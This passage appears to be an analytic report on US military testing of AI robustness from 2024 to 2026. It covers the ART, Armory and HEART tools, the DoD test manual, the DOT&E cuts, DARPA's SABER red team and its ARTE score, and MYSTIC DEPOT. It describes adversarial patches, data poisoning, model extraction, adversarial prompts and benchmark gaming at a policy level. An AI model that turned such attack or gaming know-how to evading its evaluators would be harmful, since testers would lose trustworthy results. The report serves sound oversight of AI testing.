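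Two Six had promised JATIC a release of Armory every quarter. It published versions in January, February and June 2024, the last being 24.6.1 on June 26, and piwheels listed no newer version of *armory-library* in October 2025. Three people made 73 changes in the year to July 2025, but these were not released, so anyone who installed the library in the usual way would have missed them. As of September 2025, the last update to the public code recorded by Ecosyste.ms was on July 14.

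At about that time, armory-library had 61 downloads a month from PyPI, while the old testbed, which its developers had told outsiders to stop using, had 227. These numbers are a poor guide to military use, because automated systems can account for a large share of such downloads and JATIC users could get the code from the program's own server. But they suggest that few people outside JATIC had switched to the new version.

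IBM maintained HEART for longer, releasing version 0.7.0 on July 8, 2025, and its documentation still described that version in July 2026. Development of both JATIC tools therefore seems to have slowed or stopped in the summer of 2025, while ART was still receiving updates that December. The end of a contract would explain the timing, but IBM may also have considered HEART finished. A tester who starts with HEART in 2026 should check that it still works with the current versions of ART and MAITE.

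In July 2026, CDAO's *Analytic Tools* still listed JATIC among the office's tools and included robustness testing and reproducibility among the program's aims. It didn't name the individual tools, so it's unclear from the listing whether CDAO still supplies ART, Armory or HEART. Other developers were also still building on JATIC's work. PyPI's *Checkmaite* describes an application that its developers created to bring all the JATIC tools together and have since extended beyond them.

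The delivery of ART and Armory and a period of paid maintenance for both are well documented, but evidence that programs used them is harder to find. In late 2024, Kitware still described moving the tools into more operational settings and getting more of the military to adopt them as goals for the second phase of JATIC.

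## Pentagon test rules and the evidence of use, 2024 to 2026

A program office may never use a free testing tool, but it has more reason to if a rule or contract calls for the test. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a binding manual on operational testing of AI, and in 2025 it published two advisory guidebooks for developmental testers.

### The manual for operational testers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect on December 9, 2024. DOT&E wrote it for the whole department, and programs must follow it whichever acquisition pathway they use. It also covers special access programs, which are among the most secret.

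DOT&E focused on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the correct answers, because it considered test procedures for that type of AI the most mature. Image classifiers and object detectors usually learn this way, so the manual covers the kinds of model that ART, Armory and HEART can attack. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. DOT&E still gave hallucination, a typical fault of generative models, as an example of what test plans should allow for.

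Adversarial testing is optional in some parts of the manual and compulsory in others:

| Part of the testing | Force | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing test methods | Required, with attacks only as an example | Measure the model's performance scientifically, for example its accuracy or its robustness to adversarial inputs |
| Testing the model by itself | Optional ("may include") | Track the model's performance, including under adversarial attack |
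| Testing the model inside the system | Required | Evaluate the consequences of errors and vulnerabilities |
| Live-fire testing | Required | Include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction |
| Writing test plans | Required | Give priority to cases that could push the system outside its expected limits, such as malicious data poisoning |

CDAO's JATIC program supplies tools for testing the model by itself, where adversarial testing is optional. For example, the manual allows but doesn't require an operational tester to use HEART to measure how much a patch lowers a detector's mAP. Testing the model inside the complete system is required, but the tools are less useful for that.

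The firmest requirement is in live-fire testing, which traditionally means firing weapons at a vehicle or an aircraft to find out whether it and its crew would survive. DOT&E has extended this testing to AI, so a realistic survivability test must now include attacks on the model. But under the manual, programs evaluate survivability and lethality only "as applicable", so a program with no live-fire test can avoid the requirement.

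The four attacks in the live-fire rule don't match the coverage of the tools that CDAO received:

| Attack | The manual's definition | ART | Original Armory | armory-library and HEART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deceiving an AI system so that it gives inaccurate results or fails to do its job | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the data used to train, validate or test a model | Yes | Yes | No |
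| Interrogation | Querying an AI system to obtain information | Yes, under other names | No | No |
| Extraction | Using AI to retrieve information or features from data | Only in the usual sense of copying a model | No | No |

The definition of extraction seems to be a mistake. It describes an ordinary use of AI, whereas security researchers use the word for copying a model through queries. The manual's "interrogation" is closer to that meaning. A program that followed the glossary literally could leave out model copying or include it under the wrong name. HEART covers one of the four attacks, so a live-fire team would need ART or other software for the other three.

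DOT&E did not name ART, Armory, HEART, JATIC or Dioptra in the manual's procedures. The closest it came was to have CDAO coordinate with other offices on common tools for testing AI. JATIC fits that description, but the manual does not tell programs to use it. Leaving out product names is reasonable because software changes faster than Pentagon manuals. Requiring armory-library in December 2024, for example, would have tied testers to a tool whose latest release was already six months old.

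The omission of attack strength is harder to defend. DOT&E did not specify how much the attacker should know about the model, how large a change the attacker may make, or whether the attack must account for the system's defenses. The attack in IBM's drone tutorial, a single small step of PGD, would arguably satisfy a rule that testing must "include" evasion.

### Access to the model, and who sets the pass mark

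The manual has stricter requirements for access. A program manager must make the developer's trained models, datasets and data rights available to the test team. DOT&E also tells test organizations to work with the manager on contract terms that would give them a model's architecture and trained parameters. A white-box attack such as PGD needs both, and a contractor who has promised only access to the model's outputs may refuse to supply them later. These provisions may be the most useful part of the manual for anyone who wants to run ART on a military system, although DOT&E doesn't mention attacks in connection with them.

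DOT&E also tries to prevent developers from preparing for the test. Testers must keep an independent dataset that developers never see and that shares no examples with the development data. The dataset must represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

The procedures contain no similar rule about keeping attacks secret. A contractor who knows that testers will run 20 steps of PGD can train the model against that attack, and the manual allows repeated training until the model reaches its required scores. GARD had a similar weakness because the government defined the list of attacks ahead of time. Putting ready-made attack images in the secret dataset would not help much because, like the images in APRICOT, they could not be adapted to the model being tested.

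The program also sets its own passing criteria. Its test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how testers will derive others to suit the mission. A robustness score is one of these additional measures, so it is required for passing only if the program's requirements include it.

The choice of measure can decide the outcome. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose a detector looks for 100 trucks, finds 90 and reports 10 false ones. Its recall and precision are both 90%. With an adversarial patch in the scene, it finds 85 trucks and reports 300 false ones:

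recall = 85 / 100 = 85%

precision = 85 / (85 + 300) = 22%

This detector would meet a requirement of 80% recall under attack but not one of 80% precision. Armory's developers saw the same pattern on simulated overhead images.

A program may also decide to spend little of its test budget on deception. DOT&E wants a mission-based risk assessment to guide the scope of testing, and an office could reasonably conclude that an enemy is more likely to use ordinary camouflage than adversarial patches. Hartnett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after their patches failed in the desert. That decision would be sound only if the office had some evidence about its own sensors, which it could get, for example, from a quick test with ART.

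Because test results go out of date, DOT&E requires a test strategy to list the measures that testers will need to evaluate again as the system changes and threats develop. Test plans must explain when and how often developers retrain the model, and testers must automate as much of the work as possible. A saved Armory configuration or Dioptra workflow would suit these rules well, because a team could rerun an old attack on an updated model with little extra work.

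The manual was probably still in force in mid-2026, though the evidence is indirect. It implements DoDI 5000.98, a broader instruction on operational and live-fire testing issued the same day. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists that instruction and shows no replacement up to April 2026. In July 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a separate instruction that still required testers to follow DoDI 5000.98 and two of its companion manuals. Neither source mentions the AI manual. The rules may change. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the department was planning in March 2026 to revise its policies on weapon testing.

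### Advice for developmental testers

The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 for government teams that test AI systems still in development. The department lists several reasons why these teams can no longer test comprehensively, including that models are sensitive to small changes in input. A good result in one test is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in the next, even if the inputs look almost the same.

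The department advises testers to get involved early and to check that requirements are testable, which is especially relevant to robustness. A requirement that a detector "resist adversarial attack" is too vague to test. A more testable requirement would be that the detector find 80% of trucks when an attacker who knows its weights puts a one-meter printed patch in the scene. That specifies the attacker's knowledge, the type of attack and the pass mark, though the tester would still have to decide on distances, lighting and how much effort to put into the attack. A program would have to secure the access such a test needs in its contract, and the guidebook has a section on contracting.

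Another section covers CDAO's test and evaluation strategy frameworks, whose four focus areas appear to match the four-part division in CDAO's February 2024 slides. Under the operational test manual, CDAO likewise issues guidance and best practices, while program managers and test organizations carry out the procedures. CDAO can therefore recommend a robustness test and supply the software, but a program can ignore the recommendation without breaking the manual's rules.

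The department postponed generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later editions of the guidebook. Together with the exclusion in the operational test manual, this left testers with little official help on some of the AI that the military was adopting fastest. GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examined uses including automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. The manual probably covers target recognition but not agentic AI, since most AI agents run on generative models.

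The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, covers machines that act physically without continuous human control, such as drones and uncrewed vehicles. It does not cover software that only helps people make decisions. The department describes it as guidance, "not a directive".

Its section on adversarial testing recommends that teams attack a system repeatedly with varied methods, simulate realistic enemies and check each layer of defense. The department warns that testers' assumptions about an enemy may be wrong and that repeated attacks can wear out the equipment. The section lists one technical paper for further information and tools, a 2018 study of simulation-based tests for autonomous vehicles that predates GARD.

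GARD's absence from that section is surprising because the department recommends other DARPA programs nearby. It refers readers to High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems for proving mathematically that software behaves correctly, and to Assured Autonomy for testing AI models. The sections on adversarial testing and on AI model testing and metrics don't mention ART, Armory, HEART, JATIC or Dioptra, although by then CDAO had listed ART and Armory as JATIC tools for at least 19 months.

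The advice on AI models is broader. The department suggests test cases with unexpected inputs, failed sensors and adversarial attacks, along with measures such as accuracy, precision, recall and response time. It wants programs to keep detailed records so that others can reproduce a test, and to write down before deployment how much risk they will accept. Programs set that limit themselves, as they do under the operational test manual.

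| Document | Status | Requirement on adversarial attack | Tool for it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test manual, December 2024 | Binding | Compulsory in live-fire testing, optional for the model by itself | None named in its procedures | Set by the program |
| Autonomous systems guidebook, September 2025 | Advice | Recommended | One 2018 paper in its section on adversarial testing | Set by the program |

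The department's developmental test office describes the methods and tools for testing AI as "still emerging" on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. If the office thinks no tool is mature enough to be standard, it is reasonable to give advice and let programs experiment. But each program then has to find tools and build expertise on its own, and CDAO created JATIC to avoid that duplication.

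Ordinary cyber testing has firmer rules. In February 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) set procedures for testing systems against cyberattack during development. Prioritizing such testing is defensible because the National Academies cautioned about ordinary intrusion.

### Mentions, trials and acceptance tests

Public evidence that the military uses a tool can mean very different things. In a mention, an official or a document names the tool or reports that an office has it. In a trial, somebody runs it on a model of military interest, but no purchase depends on the result. In an acceptance test, a program uses the result in deciding whether to accept or field a system. The best-documented cases from 2022 onward are mentions and one trial:

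| Case | Tool | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E's web summary of GARD, 2022 | GARD in general | The operational test office described the program | Mention |
| RAND and CSET's desert test, 2022 | ART | Researchers attacked four object detectors with digital and printed patches | Trial, outside any acquisition program |
| CDAO's slides, February 2024 | ART and Armory | CDAO listed both among JATIC's 11 tools | Mention |
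| Matt Turek's statement, March 2024 | Some GARD tools | A DARPA official confirmed the transfer to CDAO | Mention |
| NIST's Dioptra release, 2024 | Dioptra | NIST listed acquisition among the uses it envisioned | Mention |
| IBM's drone tutorial | HEART | A fictional engineer tested a public model on five public photographs | Mention |

None of these is an acceptance test. The desert test comes closest to showing what a military buyer would need to know, but the researchers chose the detectors, and no program office was waiting for the result.

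A more convincing case might resemble one in the September 2025 guidebook for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a different method that looks for hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. A team used the method before the flight test of an unnamed uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After other safety checks were complete, the team found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. An equivalent report on HEART would identify a military detector, the attack and its settings, and what the program did about the result.

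Such tests may have taken place without any public record. A program has good reason to classify a detailed account of which patches fool a targeting system, because it would help an enemy. Contractors may treat their models' weaknesses as trade secrets. The operational test manual also covers special access programs, whose existence may itself be secret. Even an unclassified test report could describe an adversarial attack without naming the software library used to create it.

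These possibilities mean that the military may have used the tools to accept or reject a system, but they are not evidence that it did. A program could disclose that it used HEART without releasing any scores, just as CDAO could publish the list of JATIC tools without explaining the weaknesses found with them.

Checking became harder in 2026, when DOT&E removed its annual reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, senior Democrats on the armed services committees, wrote in a letter released by Warren's office (2026) that all of the unclassified reports were gone by July 31. They argued that Congress had always intended the office to publish an unclassified version, and said they saw no security reason to withdraw reports that were already public. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an independent watchdog group, has since archived copies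 of the annual reports and DOT&E's lists of programs under oversight online. Researchers can still search past reports for adversarial tests, but they may have nothing comparable for programs that finish testing from 2026 onward.

Contracts could also provide evidence, since a robustness requirement would bind a supplier only if it were in the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and calls on agencies to collect lessons from AI purchases and apply them to later ones. If one program wrote a workable robustness clause, others could copy it from a shared record.

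### Fewer people to oversee the tests

In May 2025, five months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E, the office that wrote it. His order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times.

Warren and Norcross, citing GAO, wrote that the office previously had 126 authorized civilian positions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) has a table of positions by group that adds up to only 89 in May 2025, so the table apparently leaves out some of the posts. It also shows a partial recovery:

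| Group | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

These are authorized positions, so some may have been vacant. The cyber group, whose work is probably closest to testing attacks on AI, had regained most of its positions by January 2026. The air and land groups had not, although they would probably oversee many of the drones and vehicles that use object detectors.

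The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Civilian positions fell further, from 126 to 45, so the number of programs per position rose from about two to almost four. This ratio is only a rough guide to workload, because programs differ in size and not everyone in the office oversees them. GAO reports that several factors contributed to the shorter list, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it.

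The list matters for AI because DOT&E reviews and approves exceptions only for programs on it, even though all programs with the kinds of AI the manual covers must follow the manual. A program outside the list can still run a thorough adversarial test, and a service's own test organization may insist on one, but an independent office is less likely to question a weak or missing attack.

Many fast-track programs are in that position. The middle tier of acquisition skips some of the usual steps to get new equipment into use sooner. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these efforts. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of about 110. According to Warren and Norcross, GAO also raised the concern that the services might be choosing this route to avoid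 operational and live-fire tests. An AI program that did so would avoid the only part of the manual that requires attacks on the model.

The cuts also left staff with more programs, or with programs in areas they did not know well, according to GAO findings reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Someone without a background in machine learning could easily accept a robustness score from a one-step attack, because it looks the same as a score from a serious test.

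The reorganization also ended support from contractors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff told GAO they had trouble overseeing programs for about two months because they couldn't access the data. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own repository. A repository would also make adversarial tests easier to repeat if it kept the model, the attack's settings and the software versions along with the scores.

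### CDAO's move and the push for speed

In August 2025 the Pentagon also changed CDAO's reporting line, from the deputy secretary of defense to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that the move would bury the office's work. Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change instead let the office concentrate on delivering AI and move faster.

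The move may help GARD's tools, because the people who supply JATIC and the people who advise testers now work for the same under secretary. The under secretary's office publishes both guidebooks for developmental testers and could easily add HEART or ART to the next edition. The September 2025 guidebook came out only a month after the move, too soon to reflect it.

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for a wartime footing and an "AI first" force. GAO reports that it set new timelines for development and directed the department to measure what new AI capabilities contribute to missions. The strategy also made the objectivity of a model's answers a main criterion for buying it. A model could contribute to missions and give objective answers but still fail when someone puts an adversarial patch in front of the camera.

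GAO's October 2026 report examined Responsible AI, the department's program for making AI trustworthy. CDAO's Responsible AI division is tasked with speeding up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. According to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the department had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026, but CDAO had filled only three of its ten Responsible AI posts. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems that a meeting could have helped with.

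GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that respondents in four cases had no requirements that matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and in three they didn't know whether anyone would monitor the AI's output continuously. GAO selected the cases, and ten out of 378 are too few to estimate how common these gaps are. The principles also cover much more than deception, but an office that is unsure about ordinary monitoring is unlikely to have a well-developed plan for adversarial attacks. GAO recommended that CDAO define the council's role and address the staff shortage, and the department agreed to both.

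The department argues for moving faster because rivals are investing heavily in military AI and delay carries its own risks. Hegseth justified the cuts at DOT&E by arguing that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were slowing the delivery of good systems to the troops. In his order, he also projected savings of more than $300 million a year. GAO agreed that the reorganization had streamlined some of DOT&E's processes. There is also a technical argument for early fielding, because complete testing before deployment is often impossible, according to the department's guidebook on autonomous systems. The guidebook recommends that programs keep monitoring and attacking systems after the military has accepted them.

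Critics reply that the department has cut the people who would find the problems. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Warren and Norcross complained that by May 2026 the department had given no analysis to justify the cuts. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that critics also expect the savings to lead to costly mistakes.

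Early fielding exposes some faults better than others. If a detector often mistakes rocks for trucks, its operators will soon notice, and developers can collect the images and retrain it. But an enemy who has found a working adversarial patch has good reason to hide it until it is needed in combat, so months of normal operation may give no warning. To find such weaknesses before an enemy exploits them, the military needs a red team to attack the fielded system, with access to the model and enough time to adapt the attack to the system's defenses.

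## New government testing efforts: SABER and MYSTIC DEPOT

By 2025 the Pentagon had software for attacking an image model on a computer, but it lacked a team equipped to attack a complete AI-enabled system in the field. It also lacked a shared way to test the language models and agents it was adopting. In March 2025 DARPA announced a program called SABER to build the attack team. A year later, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a shared testing system under the name MYSTIC DEPOT.

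### SABER's red team and its targets

According to DARPA's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), SABER will attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones built for military use, whereas GARD excluded attacks on military systems. DARPA says on its program page, *SABER*, that it is interested in systems the military could deploy within one to three years.

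DARPA argued that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in the laboratory, with full access to the model and complete control of its input. It considered those results an upper bound on what an enemy could achieve in practice. RAND and CSET's desert test supports that view, because patches that were strong in digital form failed once printed. But a laboratory test of the model alone can also understate the danger, because an enemy can attack other parts of the system. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, listed sensors, data pipelines and communication links among those parts and said that earlier work was "overly focused on the model".

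SABER's red team can therefore combine physical objects, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, which interferes with sensors and signals, with adversarial attacks on the model. An attack counts only if it works through the AI. Breaking into a vehicle's computer to corrupt its vision model's input is in scope, but taking over the steering directly is not.

DARPA divided the work among three groups. Companies and universities supply the attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. The developers of the vehicles and drones provide their systems for testing. A government team, which may include national laboratories, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks.

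Under GARD, DARPA funded defenses and did not let research teams use the program to invent attacks. SABER funds new attacks, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) rules out work on defenses. The red team will tell the system's developers what it finds, but the developers will have to fund any repairs from other sources.

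The red team starts without passwords, preinstalled backdoors or the model's weights. DARPA also plans to compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means the attacker cannot even query the model. A program office could use that comparison to learn how much protection secrecy provides. If an attack cut a vehicle's speed by 60% when the attacker had the weights and by 5% otherwise, keeping the weights secret would be one of the vehicle's best protections. A white-box test in Armory would measure only the 60% reduction.

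DARPA planned a 24-month program with two exercises. The dates in the last column assume the program began in February 2026, when DARPA awarded the contracts described below.

| Months | Work | Planned location | Red team's aim | Estimated dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation | Contractors' sites | – | February–May 2026 |
| 5–13 | Ground vehicle exercise | Seattle | Reduce average speed | June 2026–February 2027 |
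| 14–22 | Drone exercise | West Point, New York | Make missions fail | March–November 2027 |
| 23–24 | Final reports and tools | Contractors' sites | – | December 2027–January 2028 |

Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which provides a baseline, and adds SABER's new techniques in the other three. A vehicle with several kinds of sensor may be hard to fool with a patch that affects only its cameras, so DARPA told bidders to consider all the sensors.

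### A score for the attackers

DARPA's main metric, AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE), rates the attackers:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The θ terms are weights that sum to 1. A more damaging, quicker or cheaper attack gives a higher ARTE.

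Suppose a vehicle averages 10 miles an hour normally and 8 under attack, so P is 0.8. If T is 0.6, C is 0.4, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost:

ARTE = 1 / (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 1.54

In a later experiment, the red team halves the time and the cost, but the vehicle still averages 8 miles an hour:

ARTE = 1 / (0.40 + 0.075 + 0.05) = 1.90

That is a gain of 24%. DARPA's targets are gains of 10% over the baseline in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth. This team would therefore meet the sixth-month target without slowing the vehicle any further. To gain 40% through damage alone, it would have to cut the average speed to about 4.3 miles an hour.

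Rewarding quick, cheap attacks makes sense because an enemy is more likely to use them, but a program office deciding whether to accept a vehicle needs to see P separately. The targets also depend on the baseline, as GARD's DIBD did, so a poor first attack makes later progress look better. The weights may change between exercises, in which case the ARTE scores for vehicles and drones could not be compared directly.

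*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for bidders (Bastian, 2025), calls 1/ARTE a proxy for operational security risk. It is easy to misread, because 1/ARTE is lowest when an attack is cheap, quick and damaging, so a low number means a high risk.

### SABER in 2026

DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the known awards came about three months later. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $3,888,370 contract for a BAE Systems subsidiary, dated February 1. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another award from the same day, for $4,699,075, but does not name the recipient. It may have been Kitware, a JATIC contractor, which announced on May 4 a two-year, $4 million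 SABER contract for software and participation in field tests (Kitware, 2026).

If DARPA kept to its 24-month plan after those awards, the red team had finished three of its four experiments on ground vehicles by the end of November 2026. Public evidence confirms the contracts but not the experiments or their results. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance or higher, and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish. Outside laboratories could download GARD's data and rerun its tests, but they will probably never be able to do the same with SABER's.

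SABER has a more direct route to military testers than GARD had, because DARPA named DOT&E, Cyber Command and an Army office for simulation and test equipment as intended recipients of its toolkit. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said that red-teaming should become part of how the department acquires, tests, fields and maintains AI. The toolkit could help fill the gap on attack strength in DOT&E's manual. But DOT&E lost most of its staff about two months after DARPA named it as a recipient, so it may have few people to use the toolkit.

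### What MYSTIC DEPOT asked for

SABER excludes language models. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming them but neglecting the older kinds of machine learning used on the battlefield. MYSTIC DEPOT covers any AI system, but much of what DIU asked for applies mainly to language models and agents. The request came two months after the Pentagon's new AI strategy called for faster adoption.

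DIU wanted an evaluation harness, software that gives tasks to an AI system, records what it does, and scores and reports the results. It also wanted benchmarks, meaning tasks and scoring rules, written for government work. The solicitation, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, called for "rigorous, reproducible, vendor-agnostic assessment" that many programs could share. The harness had to work on unclassified systems, in classified clouds and on air-gapped networks, which are not connected to outside networks.

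DIU requires that the harness give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). This is hard to achieve when vendors offer different access to their models. If one company hands over its model's weights and another only lets testers query its model, testers can run a white-box attack on the first model and may find more failures there. A fair comparison would give the attacker the same access to both models or report the white-box results separately.

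The benchmarks had to resist gaming, for example by a vendor that trains its model on the questions. One safeguard is to keep the test data unpublished, as NIST's 2026 evaluation program does (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Running the model on an isolated government network can also help, because the questions stay on that network, whereas a vendor may be able to see questions sent to its own computers. But a vendor that receives a score after every new version can still adjust its model to the test, so the government would need to replace questions regularly.

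According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, vendors had to establish performance baselines using open models. Anyone with an open model's weights can check its baseline score. But the choice of model matters, as the choice of baseline defenses did for GARD, because a product that easily beats an old open model may be no better than a current one that is free to download.

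DIU also wanted to know whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. Suppose analysts classify 80 of 100 images correctly alone, an AI system classifies 85, and the two together classify 83. DIU would have to test them together to see that the AI helped the analysts, but that the analysts overruled it in some cases where it was right.

### Compared with Armory and Dioptra

Armory and Dioptra already did part of this for image models. In the table, "could do" includes work that a user would have to set up.

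| MYSTIC DEPOT requirement | What Armory or Dioptra could do for image models | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test any vendor's system | ART gives different models the same commands, and Dioptra runs the user's own Python code | Standard connections to language models and agents |
| Reproducible tests | Armory fixes settings and software, and Dioptra keeps snapshots of code and workflows | A record of each step an agent takes and the tools it uses |
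| Government benchmarks | Armory supplies scenarios with public data, and Dioptra users supply their own | Tasks for three classification levels and rules for scoring written answers |
| Resistance to gaming | A user can test on private data, but Armory's own datasets are public | A process for keeping tests secret and replacing them |
| Automated red-teaming | Both can run ART's attacks | Adversarial prompts and attacks on agents |
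| Isolated networks | Both could probably run there if someone first copied in the software, model and data | One supported system for every classification level |
| Continuous testing | Saved configurations and workflows make tests easy to repeat | Automatic testing of each new model |
| Stress and poor networks | A user could write a test | Ready-made simulations of both |
| Human-AI teams | Neither has a ready-made test | Trials that compare people, AI and both together |
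| Reports for decision-makers | Both save scores, and neither sets a pass mark | A clear explanation of what counts as a good score |

The requirements in the first three rows were already partly met for image models. Armory and Dioptra also had the basic tools for running attacks automatically. The requirements involving secrecy, poor networks and trials with people would have been new for image models too, because both testbeds mainly test the model itself.

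Language models make automated red-teaming harder to standardize. An adversarial prompt is text meant to make the model break its instructions or give a bad answer. It has no simple equivalent of an image's perturbation budget, and a person or another AI model has to judge whether the answer is wrong or harmful. If an AI model is the judge, its errors affect the score.

To test an agent, a tester has to check its actions, such as which files it changed or which messages it sent, as well as what it wrote. The tester also needs a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. DIU asked for a way to audit agents safely. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole task only about 82% of the time. Many agents also respond differently when given the same task twice, so one successful run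 is weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

DIU asked for software that could run "adversarial prompts and attack patterns", but a fixed list of attacks has the same weakness here as it does in tests of image models. The software would also need to run adaptive attacks for its scores to stay valid over time.

### No announced award, and little sign of reuse

Responses to DIU were due on March 24, 2026. Under its general rules for such solicitations, DIU may invite a company with a promising brief and pitch to submit a full proposal if money is available, so a solicitation does not guarantee a contract. Neither DIU nor the trade press appears to have announced a MYSTIC DEPOT award or result by early December 2026, although DIU could have made an award without publicizing it.

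DARPA does not mention GARD, Armory or Dioptra in SABER's program description, its answers to bidders or Bastian's slides. ART appears only in a web address crediting a picture, on a slide where Bastian states that no adequate tools exist for operational red-teaming. That judgment is defensible, because ART attacks models and SABER has to attack whole vehicles. SABER may still be using ART, since its baseline experiments rely on existing tools, which DARPA told bidders it had surveyed with the help of a separate request for information.

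DefenseScoop, Peck and ExecutiveGov don't mention any of the earlier testbeds in covering MYSTIC DEPOT either. But DIU asked for a design with interchangeable parts, so a company could connect ART or HEART to test image models and spend its effort on language models and agents. Both libraries are free, and a bidder could use them whether or not DIU's notice names them.
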